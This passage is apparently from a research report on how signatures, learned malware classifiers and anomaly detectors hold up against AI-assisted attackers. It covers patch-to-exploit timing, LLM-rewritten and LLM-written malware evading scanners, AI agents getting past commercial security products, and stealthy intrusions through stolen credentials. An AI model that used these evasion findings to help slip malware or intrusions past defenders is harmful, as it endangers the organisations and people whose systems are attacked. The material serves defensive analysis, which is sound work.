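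If a security company starts work on a signature when the fixed version comes out, an attacker working at Sol's pace would have a head start of about 91 hours, even if the company could write and distribute the signature instantly. If the company takes a day, the head start grows to about 115 hours. Against a slower attacker who needs three weeks after the release to build an exploit, the same one-day signature would arrive 20 days before the exploit.

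Defenders could recover much of the lost time by having a model watch for fixes in the same way. A company that read the source code as closely as Sol did, in five hours, would have its signature ready at the same time as the exploit.

This was a single test, and its timing was partly luck, since the fix appeared just before Sol started. The exploit also requires that the attacker can already run code inside the sandbox. When software's source code is private, outsiders usually see a fix only when the update comes out, so an attacker has less of a head start over the defender.

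However, evidence from real attacks supports the same conclusion. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* says that the time between a flaw's publication and its active exploitation fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. In November 2026, Google described a set of AI agents called exploit_agent, which it had found on an attacker's exposed server. Markovic reports that exploit_agent compares popular web applications before and after a fix, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it, all without human involvement. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Google had not, as of September, seen attackers use a fully autonomous system for zero-day attacks on real targets. The November finding is consistent with that, because exploit_agent starts from published fixes.

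Speed also produces a lot of rubbish. Markovic notes that defenders now have to sort through many AI-written exploits that don't work.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A FrontierCyber score covers the whole job, so it is hard to tell whether a model improved by finding more flaws or by exploiting them better. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI of the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, treats the two skills separately. The distinction matters for signatures because finding more flaws gives attackers more zero-days, while writing better exploits also lets them take advantage of flaws that others have published more quickly.

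Epoch AI found a clear jump in Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits. It built an index from about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model constructs exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on flaw-finding was much less clear. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. The number of serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on the search.

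The most direct test of that possibility was on curl, a heavily audited software library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools to check it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But those earlier checks may have left little to find, which makes curl a hard test for any new tool. The maintainers said that false alarms were few, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly because a model that can write an exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

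In a June review that predates Astra's results, Epoch AI concluded that if such models became widely available, makers would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. Astra's successful runs cost less, which suggests that newer models' gains do not come only from heavier spending, although FrontierCyber can't show how much of the gain is in finding flaws.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the model had improved significantly on multi-step simulated attacks. But the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported in a news article on the tests.

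### Does a new exploit mean an undetected attack?

Even if signatures can't match a zero-day, defenders can still notice an attacker who uses one, because an exploit is usually only one step in an attack. After breaking in, the attacker may still have to gain more access, install malware and take data out, and defenders can recognise any of those steps.

Suppose a signature has a 50% chance of catching a known exploit, and other layers have a 40% chance of catching each later step. If the chances are independent, which is generous to the defender, the attack's novelty matters less than how much the attacker still has to do:

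| Attack | Chance that defenders catch it |
|---|---|
| Known exploit, then three more steps | 89% |
| New exploit, then three more steps | 78% |
| New exploit, then one more step | 40% |
| New exploit that achieves the goal by itself | 0% |

The attacks on BeyondTrust's software resemble the upper rows. The exploit was new, but the attackers then raised their access rights, stole data and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners and two programs researchers already knew, SNOWLIGHT and SPARKRAT. Google's AI-developed zero-day worked only with a valid password, so its users still had to do the ordinary work of obtaining one. Even a new flaw may be of a familiar type. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers but said it had not found entirely new classes of flaw.

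Google wrote in November that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same". This offers little reassurance about zero-days, because Google was describing AI frameworks that attack through stolen passwords and unpatched systems. Google also expects these tools to become stealthier, and already regards their speed and scale as a new problem. Speed matters because an alert about data theft has limited value if it arrives an hour after the data was taken.

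Some of the flaws in Irregular's tests belong in the bottom row. The database flaw could let an attacker turn read-only access into full control in one step, without installing malware or reaching a second machine. Sol also found a flaw in several current phone models that let a malicious app read, change or delete other apps' files. Once the app was installed, the user didn't have to do anything else for the attack to work. Devices at the edge of a network are another weak point, because customers often can't run monitoring software on them. Greig reports that edge and security appliances accounted for 14% of the flaws that attackers exploited between January and August.

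The evidence is also incomplete, because Google can count a zero-day only after somebody has discovered it, and can describe what followed a break-in only if investigators found traces. Attacks with familiar later steps are easier to find, so they are probably overrepresented in these reports. An attack that used a new exploit and did nothing recognisable afterwards could be missing both from August's 22 and from Google's account of how intrusions usually proceed.

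## Evading and outdating learned classifiers

A learned classifier doesn't need an earlier copy of an attack, so it can catch some malware that no signature covers. It can lose accuracy when an attacker alters a file until the classifier scores it as harmless, or when malware in general changes until it no longer resembles the training data.

### From a file to a score

A classifier scores a file using a list of numbers, called features, that other software first extracts from the file. EMBER, a public dataset and toolkit for Windows programs, uses 2,381 features. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo et al., 2026) lists the main kinds: how often each byte value occurs, statistics on text strings, details of the file's header and sections, and the software libraries the program imports.

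In training, an algorithm receives the features of many files, each labeled "harmful" or "harmless", and adjusts a formula until the harmful files score high and the harmless ones low. The simplest formula is a weighted sum. Suppose it adds 3 points if a file's contents are unusually random and 2 points if the file has no valid certificate, and the alarm threshold is 4. A file with both features scores 5, so it raises an alarm even if nobody has seen it before. Real classifiers combine thousands of features in more complicated ways, but they also catch new malware because much of it shares features with old malware.

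The features are only clues, though. A compressed installer from a small company that hasn't bought a certificate would also score 5, and malware with a stolen certificate would score 3 at most.

### A definition of evasion

Call the original malicious file z, its features φ(z), the classifier's score h and the alarm threshold τ. An altered file z′ evades the classifier if two conditions hold:

- h(φ(z′)) < τ, so there is no alarm.
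- z′ still does the same harm as z.

*PhantomCall* (2026), a study of attacks on malware classifiers, uses essentially this definition. The second condition is difficult to check because no general procedure can tell whether two programs do the same thing. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) instead count z′ as equivalent to z if both give the same results on every test in a set. They also ask whether the altered file would look plausible to a person and survive automatic processing, such as the removal of unused code.

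A reported evasion rate therefore depends on how thoroughly the researchers tested the second condition. If they didn't test it, a file that no longer runs counts as a successful evasion.

### Why programs are harder to alter than pictures

Much of the research on fooling classifiers began with images, where an attacker can change any pixel to any other colour and still have a valid picture. But *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes that changing a single byte of a program can make it do something else or crash.

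The features also make evasion harder. An image classifier works more or less directly on the pixels, so an attacker who knows which pixel values would lower the score can set them. With a program, the attacker has to find working code that produces the right feature values, and such code may not exist. Adding a call to a library may also require other code, which alters more features and can push the score either way. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an evasive program can exist only if some permitted change to the features would fool the classifier, but that such a change doesn't guarantee a matching program exists.

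Attackers can be severely limited in how they change malware without breaking it. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) treats only 17 of the 2,381 features in a Windows dataset as safe to change. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), most attacks published by then did not preserve the function of the files they modified.

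Even so, Pierazzi and colleagues automated the job. In experiments on 170,000 Android apps, they generated thousands of apps that evaded a leading classifier and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average. They assumed the attacker had perfect knowledge of the classifier.

An attacker who alters a picture to fool a classifier has to keep it looking the same to a person, which limits how much they can change. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that malware has no such limit, because it is still malware if it still does harm, however many bytes have changed.

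Language models are well suited to this situation because they rewrite source code directly, so nobody has to work backwards from a list of features to a program. The remaining difficulty is making sure the rewritten program still does what the original did.

### What the attacker knows

Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of attacker. The first has the model and can calculate which changes to a file would lower its maliciousness score. The second can only query the model by submitting files and observing the verdict or score. The third can't query the model, so it practises on a substitute, hoping that whatever fools the substitute will also fool the target.

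Defenders sometimes give attackers full knowledge of a classifier without meaning to. Gmail used a model called Magika to identify each attachment's type and send it to a scanner for that type. Google had published Magika, so Nasr and colleagues could work on an exact copy. They misled it in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a file and, with Gmail's permission, showed that malware could get through the whole filter this way. Google has since deployed a hardened version. An attacker who doesn't know certain secrets of the new model succeeds only 20% of the time when changing 50 bytes.

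Substitutes can work well. Yang and colleagues gave a simulated attacker 10% of the defender's training data, and between 71% and 100% of the malware got past the defender's classifier, depending on the dataset and the size of the changes. However, the researchers only altered lists of features and didn't build the corresponding programs.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, compared an attacker who had the model with one who could only query it for scores. The attacker with the model succeeded every time, and the other succeeded 13% of the time. But the first attack also changed the classifier's input directly, without having to produce a working program, while the second had to alter real files. The choice of classifier also matters a great deal, since the same query attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against a different classifier,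 MalConv.

### Concept drift

Classifiers also lose accuracy when nobody is targeting them, because the files they process increasingly differ from their training data. Researchers call this concept drift. *FARM* (2026) distinguishes new malware families from changes within known ones. Changes within a family can be made for reasons other than evading detection. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) mentions bug fixes, new functions and updated compilers alongside deliberate disguise.

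For years, many experiments hid this decline. TESSERACT, a 2019 paper by Pendlebury and colleagues, described two sources of bias. If researchers split old and new files at random into training and test sets, the classifier trains on some malware that is newer than files in the test set. And if the test set contains an unrealistic proportion of malware, the results won't carry over to real use.

Detection results still depend heavily on whether the test files are newer than the training files. Giri and colleagues divided their files without regard to date, and their ordinary classifier detected 99.8% of the malware in the test set. Li and colleagues trained their detector on past files and tested it on the following month's, and it caught an average of 70% of the malware. The studies used different files, features and thresholds, so drift can't explain the whole gap.

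The detector Li and colleagues tested, AdvDA, caught only about 70% of malicious files, even though it was designed to adapt to drift and had fresh labels each month. They trained it on Windows malware from March to May 2024 and 500 labelled files from the latest month, then tested it on the next month's files. They repeated this for five months, from August to December. In each of those months, between 35% and 50% of the malware families had been absent the month before.

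Adapting to drift also did not protect AdvDA from an attacker with full knowledge of the model, who still evaded it every time.

### Detecting drift, and attacking the detector

Some defenders add a drift detector, a second model that flags files unlike the training data for an analyst to check. To get through, malware then has to look harmless to the classifier and ordinary to the drift detector.

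Yang and colleagues tested this combination with two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent. In most of the experiments, a simulated analyst inspected the 500 most unusual files in a month and blocked any malware among them. Against CADE, an attacker had to get the size of the change to a file right, because bigger changes could make the attack less successful. They made the classifier more confident that the file was harmless, but they also produced feature values unlike anything in the training data, so CADE sent the file to the analyst.

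CADE's advantage comes from measuring how far a file is from typical harmless files. Transcendent instead measures how far a file is from the boundary between harmful and harmless, so it can treat a heavily altered file as normal if the file falls far on the harmless side. The protection also took a lot of analysts' time, since the 500 files they had to review were 8% of the Windows test month and 12% of the Android one.

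It is also hard to tell early that a classifier is going out of date. Kalný and colleagues trained simple rule-based classifiers on data from successive periods for six malware families, and checked whether changes in the rules predicted a loss of accuracy. Only one of their setups gave a positive correlation between the two for every pair of families, and no method was best for all of them.

### Detection rates for AI-written malware

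Two studies have used VirusTotal to measure how scanners respond to malware written or rewritten by language models.

*LLMalMorph* (2025) started with the source code of ten existing Windows malware programs and used an open model with 22 billion parameters to produce 618 variants. Of these, 449 had a lower detection rate than the original. Figures for seven of the ten programs show how uneven the effect was:

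| Program | Scanners flagging the original | Scanners flagging the average variant | Less-detected variants that kept their function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector | 72% | 41% | 75% |
| RansomWar | 66% | 50% | 56% |
| HiddenVNC | 77% | 65% | 75% |
| Dexter | 83% | 72% | 67% |
| Fungus | 74% | 63% | 31% |
| Babuk | 72% | 70% | 30% |
| Conti | 65% | 64% | 20% |

The average score fell most for Exeinfector, a program of only 230 lines. It barely changed for Conti and Babuk, two well-known ransomware families, and most of their variants that did score lower no longer behaved like the original, so they are not evasions by the definition above. A person also had to fix errors before many of the variants would compile, though this took only about 80 seconds per variant on average.

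*LLMalMorph* also reports success rates of up to 91% against a learned classifier, but this is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers tried three classifiers, each set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Two flagged none of the ten original programs, so there was no detection to evade, and the third flagged four. The 91% comes from applying one style of rewriting to one of those four programs, and probably means that 10 of 11 variants evaded detection.

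In *MalGEN*, Saha and Shukla (2025) had eight small open models, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, write new malware from descriptions of its purpose. Each model worked from 120 descriptions, each for both Windows and Linux, and 977 of the 1,920 attempts produced a program that could run. On average, roughly three to five of VirusTotal's 75 scanners flagged a program, depending on the model that wrote it (a mean detection rate of 0.038 to 0.071). 46% of the programs evaded every scanner.

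The contrast with *LLMalMorph* makes sense because rewritten malware keeps much of a program that scanner companies already have on file, while they have no record of a newly written one.

### From public scanners to real products

The mean detection rate of 0.05 may differ from the share of these programs that a customer's antivirus software would catch. VirusTotal's results mostly reflect signatures and other static checks, as both studies acknowledge, while a product on a customer's computer can also watch the program run. A customer also uses only one or two products, which may be much better or worse than the average across 75 products.

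Saha and Shukla's own follow-up shows how much static checks can miss. They ran the programs in a sandbox and gave the records of their behaviour to seven standard classifiers, none of which had trained on AI-written malware. These detected between 63% and 76% of the programs, compared with 84% to 93% of the conventional malware in a benchmark. So the new programs were harder to recognise by behaviour too, but far less so than the scanner results suggest. (The published precision figures imply that some harmless programs were in this test, although the paper describes only malicious ones.)

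A program may also be flagged by few scanners because it does little harm. Scanning was the most common capability in the *MalGEN* programs, present in 67%, and collecting system information and listing files were among the most frequent techniques. Plenty of harmless software does these things. About a third of the programs showed behaviour typical of ransomware, and missing those is harder to excuse. But the programs ran without a network connection, so the test could not show whether they would have managed to send out stolen data. The study also did not test harmless programs packaged in the same way, which would have been a useful comparison.

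Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) come much closer to real conditions in *BypassGym*. They installed six commercial security products on Windows machines and asked AI agents to write a program that could run a given piece of known attack software without the product stopping it. To count as a success, the attack software had to contact its controller, carry out a command and transfer files. Five lightweight models made 90 runs of up to ten rounds each, and 71 succeeded. Without an agent's help, the same attack software got past the products in only 3 of 18 combinations. Bitdefender was the hardest product to evade, with 5 successes in 15 runs, compared with 66 in 75 for the other five products combined.

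This is strong evidence that deployed products can fail against modest models. The products in the Unit 42 study caught every sample that reached customers, but those samples were older, and the agents here could revise their programs to evade each product.

Yuan and colleagues deliberately ignored alerts in *BypassGym*, so a product counts as beaten if it let the program run, even if it reported the program to an analyst. Irregular's evasion challenges are stricter about alerts, which may be one reason the much stronger GPT-6 Astra scored only about half on them. The products in *BypassGym* combine signatures, classifiers and behavioural checks, and the results can't show which of these failed.

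### Training on evasive files

The most common countermeasure is adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled evasive files to the training data. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that Lucas and colleagues used it to cut an attack's success rate from 90% to 5%, but training took 8 to 12 times as long as usual. For classifiers that examine network traffic, *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports a smaller fall, from 56% to 25%, though the size of the fall varied between attacks.

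Li and colleagues measured the costs in most detail. They trained versions of AdvDA on different evasive examples and attacked each version in two ways:

| Evasive examples in training | Success of direct changes to the input | Success of changes to real files | Unaltered malware detected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13% | 70% | 1× |
| Small direct changes | 76% | 14% | 67% | 3.8× |
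| Large direct changes | 12% | 10% | 58% | about 3.8× |
| Altered recent files | 100% | 5% | 70% | 3.2× |
| Altered recent and older files | 100% | 3% | 31% | 77× |

Attacks that change real files succeed least often against the version in the bottom row, but that version is a terrible detector. Multiplying the share of unaltered malware a version detects by the share of these attacks that fail gives a rough estimate of how much altered malware it would catch. The version trained without evasive examples detects 70% of unaltered malware, and 13% of the attacks on it succeed, so it would catch 70% of 87%, or about 61 files in 100. Training on altered recent files raises this to about 66, and adding the older files lowers it to about 30, even though fewer attacks succeed. The true numbers are probably somewhat lower, because Li and colleagues attacked only malware that every version could detect,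 which tends to be the most obvious malware.

A more capable attacker can weaken this defense, because the defender has to predict the attack and the attacker can choose a different one. Training on small changes held the success rate of small-change attacks to about 3%, but attacks using large changes still succeeded 76% of the time. Training on altered files gave no protection against direct changes to the input.

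The quality of the practice attacks also matters. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that training on correctly labelled evasive samples consistently lowered evasion rates, but that many of its samples could fool only weaker classifiers. Defenders could use capable AI here, since better models should produce better practice attacks. Adversarial training may also help slightly against drift. In *REPLICANT* (2026), it at first lowered F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, by between 3.1 and 5.6 points. Over the longer test period, four of the seven classifiers did slightly better than before.

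### Guarantees within a limit

Certified robustness aims to prove mathematically that no change smaller than a certain size can alter the classifier's verdict, whoever makes the change.

One defense divides a file into chunks, classifies each separately and takes a majority vote. Suppose 17 of 20 chunks look malicious. An attacker who controls six chunks can at most narrow the vote to 11 to 9, so the file is still classified as malicious. With seven chunks, the attacker can force a tie. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) derives guarantees of this kind for attackers who overwrite or insert a limited part of a file.

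Giri and colleagues' system instead makes 50 copies of a file's feature list, deletes some features and adds random noise to others in each copy, and uses the majority verdict. It then calculates a cautious lower limit p on the probability that a random copy gets that verdict. Any change to the features smaller than the guaranteed radius R should not change the verdict. The radius is R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance on the bell curve. In their example, 90 of 100 copies look malicious, p is about 0.78 and σ is 0.3, so R is about 0.23.

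The method had little effect on accuracy. On unaltered files, the voting classifier was as accurate as the ordinary one, at 99.8%, but it had to score each file 50 times. Applying the method to MalConv lowered MalConv's detection rate from 99.3% to 97.1%.

The guarantee also covers only small changes. At that noise level, even a unanimous vote of 50 copies gives a radius of less than 0.3. If one feature is a simple count, such as the number of text strings in the file, adding a single string moves the file by 1 and takes it outside the guarantee. The guarantee also may not strictly hold, because the formula comes from work on images in which every input value receives noise, and here only some features do.

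The attacks in the tests were also weak. After a standard tool rewrote the malware, even the ordinary classifier still caught 99.8% of the files. The voting classifier's advantage appeared when the researchers added random noise, which is a poor substitute for an attacker who chooses each change. With noise in 40% of the feature groups, the voting classifier detected 99.6% of malware, and the ordinary classifier detected 87%.

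A valid certificate holds against any attacker, however capable, as long as the changes stay within its limit. A more capable attacker gets around it by making larger changes. A language model that rewrites a whole program will usually be far outside any guarantee published so far.

### Frequent retraining

Defenders usually respond to drift by retraining, which takes little computing. An update of AdvDA took about a quarter of an hour on one graphics card. Labelling takes more effort, because somebody has to analyse new files to find out which are malicious. *Trident* (2026) describes retraining on expert labels as effective but costly and slow. Defenders can save some computing by retraining only when they detect drift. In work that Kalný and colleagues cite, this reduced the number of retrained models by about 40%, with accuracy within 0.5% of retraining on a fixed schedule.

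*SEED* (2026) warns that retraining a classifier on new malware can make it forget older malware, which is a problem because old families come back. Attackers can also supply some of the new training files. Yang and colleagues simulated an attacker who adds specially prepared but correctly labelled harmless files to the training data. On Android data, with 4,000 such files and small changes to the malware, about 87% of the malware got past the classifier alone, compared with about 72% when the attacker had not touched the training data. On Windows data, the gain was smaller and sometimes negative.

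Attackers make retraining less effective mainly by working faster. If AI lets malware authors produce new families faster, labels become outdated sooner and defenders need more of them. AI could also speed up labelling, so the outcome depends on which side gains more.

### Limits on queries

An attacker who learns by querying a classifier often has to submit many similar files, which a defender can watch for. *MalProtect* (2023) reports tests in which query attacks on unprotected classifiers succeeded more than 70% of the time on average. Earlier monitoring systems, which mostly looked for similar queries, let more than 60% succeed in most cases. The MalProtect system, which combines several kinds of analysis, limited the success rate to at most about 18%.

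Monitors that flag similar submissions raise false alarms, because harmless users submit similar files too. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these monitors can detect at a given false-alarm rate. More skilled attackers worsen this trade-off between detection and false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes attacks that adapt to keep successive queries just different enough to escape notice.

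Monitoring works only where the defender can see an attacker's queries. According to *Trident*, malware developers often test early versions on public detection tools, and an attacker can also buy a security product and test files on a private machine. Microsoft's larger cloud models are easier to protect by monitoring than the small ones on each customer's computer.

More capable attackers also need fewer attempts. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) reports success rates of up to 97% with an average of three attempts, although it worked with features rather than finished apps. Any practical limit on queries would still allow three attempts.

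Giving the attacker less feedback may be a more effective defense. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, detailed reports on why a program had failed helped the agents improve the next version, but a bare pass or fail did not. However, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, the most successful model, got past the product on its first attempt in 13 of its 18 runs, before receiving any feedback from the protected machine.

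## Anomaly detection, false alarms and imitation

Learned classifiers need a steady supply of labelled malware. Anomaly detectors train on ordinary activity instead, so in principle they can catch new kinds of attack.

### How a detector learns what is normal

Take the accounts clerk who received the invoice. A simple anomaly detector for the clerk's account works like this:

1. The security team chooses what to measure, such as login times, the machines the account contacts and the amount of data it downloads each day.
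2. The detector records these measurements for some weeks and calculates an average and a typical spread for each. Suppose the clerk downloads 200 megabytes a day on average, with a standard deviation of 50.
3. It scores each new day by its distance from the average in standard deviations, z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the day's amount, μ the average and σ the standard deviation. A day with 450 megabytes scores 5.
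4. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 3, the alarm goes off above 350 megabytes.

None of these steps uses information about attacks. If an intruder copies the firm's customer records through the clerk's account in one evening, the alarm goes off whether the intruder got in with an old exploit, a zero-day or a stolen password. Real detectors apply the same idea to many measurements combined, and may compare users with colleagues in similar jobs.

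An anomaly detector treats whatever happened during its training period as normal, including the activity of any intruder who was already there. Ordinary activity also changes, so a clerk who downloads three times as much as usual at the end of the financial year will set off a false alarm.

Even if users' habits never change, false alarms add up. If daily downloads follow a bell curve, a harmless account passes the threshold about once in 740 days, so a firm with 5,000 accounts would get about seven false alarms a day from monitoring downloads alone.

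### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a network produces a million events a day, of which 10 are attacks. A detector that flags 99% of attacks and only 0.1% of harmless events will catch about 10 attacks a day and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about 1% of its alarms will be real.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector's performance. If b is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

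P(attack | alarm) = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of leaving b out and assuming that a detector with a 99% detection rate is right 99% of the time when it raises an alarm. With b at 10 in a million and D at 99%, the false-alarm rate makes an enormous difference:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Real alarms per day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
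| 1% | 10,000 | about 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 10 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 10 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | about 10 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | about 10 | 91% |

A better detection rate would hardly help. If the detector caught every attack at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only 10 of its 1,010 alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about b × D, which here is 0.001%, or one false alarm for every 100,000 harmless events. Axelsson warned that the necessary rate may be unattainable in some cases.

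Raising the threshold that far can make a detector miss nearly every attack. The simulated layer from Aljumaily and colleagues catches 62% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but would catch only about 1% at a rate of 0.001%. On this network, it would raise ten false alarms a day and catch one attack about every ten days.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* applies the same reasoning to users. So few users are hackers that someone who sets off even a good detector may be more likely innocent than guilty. Acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, so the paper analyses policies that set how long the defender waits before responding.

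Defenders can also score each account's activity over a whole day instead of scoring each event. Suppose the million events come from 10,000 accounts, and each of the 10 attacks uses a different account. With the same detection and false-alarm rates as before, the detector raises about 10 real alarms and 10 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate per event a hundredfold would have the same effect. The drawback is that the alarms come at the end of the day, when a fast intruder may have finished.

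When attackers use AI to launch more attacks, they raise the base rate, so each alarm is more likely to be real. With 100 attacks a day instead of 10, about 9% of alarms would be real instead of 1%. But analysts, already worn out by false alarms, would have ten times as many attacks to deal with.

### Unusual but harmless

Ten years after Axelsson's paper, researchers had proposed many detectors based on machine learning, but few organisations used them on real networks. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) argued that this was because finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks at which machine learning succeeds.

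Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples, but an anomaly detector has to pick out things that don't. Unfamiliar activity would always be an attack only if the training data covered every harmless activity. Real networks keep producing new harmless activity because people install software, change jobs and make mistakes.

Network traffic is also very diverse. If a clerk's downloads vary between almost nothing and several gigabytes, the range that counts as normal has to be wide, and an intruder can do a lot without leaving it.

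Sommer and Paxson also describe a semantic gap between a statistical result and its meaning for security. An analyst who receives a score of 5 for the clerk's account still has to find out whether someone is stealing records or the clerk is preparing for an audit. Mistakes also do more harm here than in many other uses of machine learning, such as recommending books, because a missed intrusion can let an attacker take a company's customer data.

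These problems are hard to see in a laboratory because researchers have little realistic traffic with every attack identified. Attackers can also adapt to the detector, which ordinary shoppers have no reason to do.

Anomaly detection is no longer rare. Microsoft's email service monitors accounts for anomalies, and an anomaly detector caught one of the most serious AI-run intrusions of 2026. But most of the difficulties come from the variety of network activity and the rarity of attacks, so a better model doesn't remove them. The semantic gap may be an exception, because a language model can read an alert together with other records, such as a note about the audit, and judge whether it has an innocent explanation.

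### Staying within the normal range

An attacker can also make an intrusion look like ordinary activity, most simply by acting slowly. The clerk's alarm goes off above 350 megabytes a day, so an intruder can copy about 150 megabytes a day on top of the clerk's own downloads. At that rate, copying 100 gigabytes would take 667 days.

A detector that never raises an alarm may still protect the firm, because an intruder has to work slowly to avoid being noticed. This protects large collections of data much better than small ones. A list of passwords could be far smaller than 150 megabytes, and an intruder would have all of it on the first day.

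Slow attacks used to require skilled people to work for months, but AI reduces that labor. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) warns that such tools make it cheaper to run a "broad, patient, multi-stage campaign". Software can carry out many slow intrusions at once, so an attacker could keep each one quiet and still steal a great deal in total.

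Intruders can also imitate a user with stolen credentials. An intruder who logs in with an accounts clerk's password and uses the firm's own software looks like the clerk to an anomaly detector, and there may be no malicious file for a signature scan or a classifier to examine. Whether the anomaly detector raises an alarm depends on how far the intruder's goal is from the clerk's job. Reading source code from the clerk's account would stand out, even if done slowly, but approving an invoice would not.

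A more capable attacker can choose accounts, times and tools that suit the goal. But if an account never does what the goal requires, using it for that goal will be unusual however skilled the attacker is. Defenders who restrict what each account normally does therefore have a better chance of noticing misuse.

Service accounts belong to software rather than people. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public warning issued on December 5, describes attackers who bypass traditional malware and take over service accounts and access tokens that "blend into normal business operations". (The FBI uses "super intelligence" broadly, to include the language models that attackers connect to their tools.) Service accounts probably make good cover because many already work at night and at machine speed.

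The FBI recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that permit only a specific task. This is closer to a defense that holds up as attackers become more capable than to detection, because an expired token doesn't work however natural the intruder's behaviour looks.

### Intrusions without malware

According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), 82% of the company's detections in 2025 were malware-free, up from 51% in 2020. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report Wrapped* (2026) explains that attackers used valid credentials, approved software connections and other trusted routes. Attackers abused valid accounts in 35% of the cloud incidents that CrowdStrike recorded.

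The 82% is a share, so it doesn't show that malware became less common. If the number of detections with malware had stayed the same since 2020, malware-free detections would have had to grow about 4.4 times to reach that share. Both numbers may well have grown.

CrowdStrike's 82% figure for malware-free intrusions is a share of the attacks it detected, not of all attacks. Intrusions without malware are probably easier to miss because they give defenders less to find, so their true share could be higher. But defenders still noticed every malware-free intrusion counted in the figure. The figure is good evidence that scanning files is no longer enough, but it doesn't show that imitation usually succeeds.

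The figure covers attackers of every kind, including people who typed in a stolen password, and the change began before AI agents could carry out intrusions, so this is not mainly evidence about AI. AI could still change how many attackers can work this way and how well they do it.

### Speed at the expense of stealth

Most of the AI agents that defenders have caught in live intrusions so far have been conspicuous. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that several groups were using open-source agent frameworks, many of them built for authorised security tests. These frameworks let a language model run hacking tools and choose the next step based on the results. Markovic quotes Google as saying that they "trade stealth for velocity".

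These attacks are already widespread. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert issued on November 13, describes a framework that attackers have used since at least August against organisations around the world, in sectors including finance, government, defense, energy and healthcare. In South Korea, they stole about 67,000 people's personal information from financial institutions. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that both criminals and nation-states use the framework.

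The noise may reflect who uses agents as much as what agents can do. Google's *The evolving role of the red team*, an article about specialists who test their own organisation's systems by attacking them, argues that attackers with a specific target hesitate to give critical steps to unpredictable agents, because the noise could make them lose expensive tools or access that took a long time to gain. Ransomware gangs and criminals who sell access to networks care more about volume, so they accept some loss of precision.

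If that is right, careful attackers will start using agents once agents become predictable enough, which could lead to the stealthier attacks that Google Threat Intelligence Group expects. Some may already be using agents undetected. Still, the noise is consistent with GPT-6 Astra's results, which were much weaker on evasion than on breaking in.

Noise helps defenders only if they react before the attacker has finished, and recent intrusions leave them little time:

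| What the attackers did | Time taken | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Moved from the first machine to another (average for criminal intrusions, 2025) | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Went from choosing a target to privileged access (some ARTEX intrusions, 2026) | under 3 hours | FBI |
| Planned, built and ran a mass theft of credentials from a compromised cloud resource (one case, 2026) | under 6 hours | SecurityBrief Asia |

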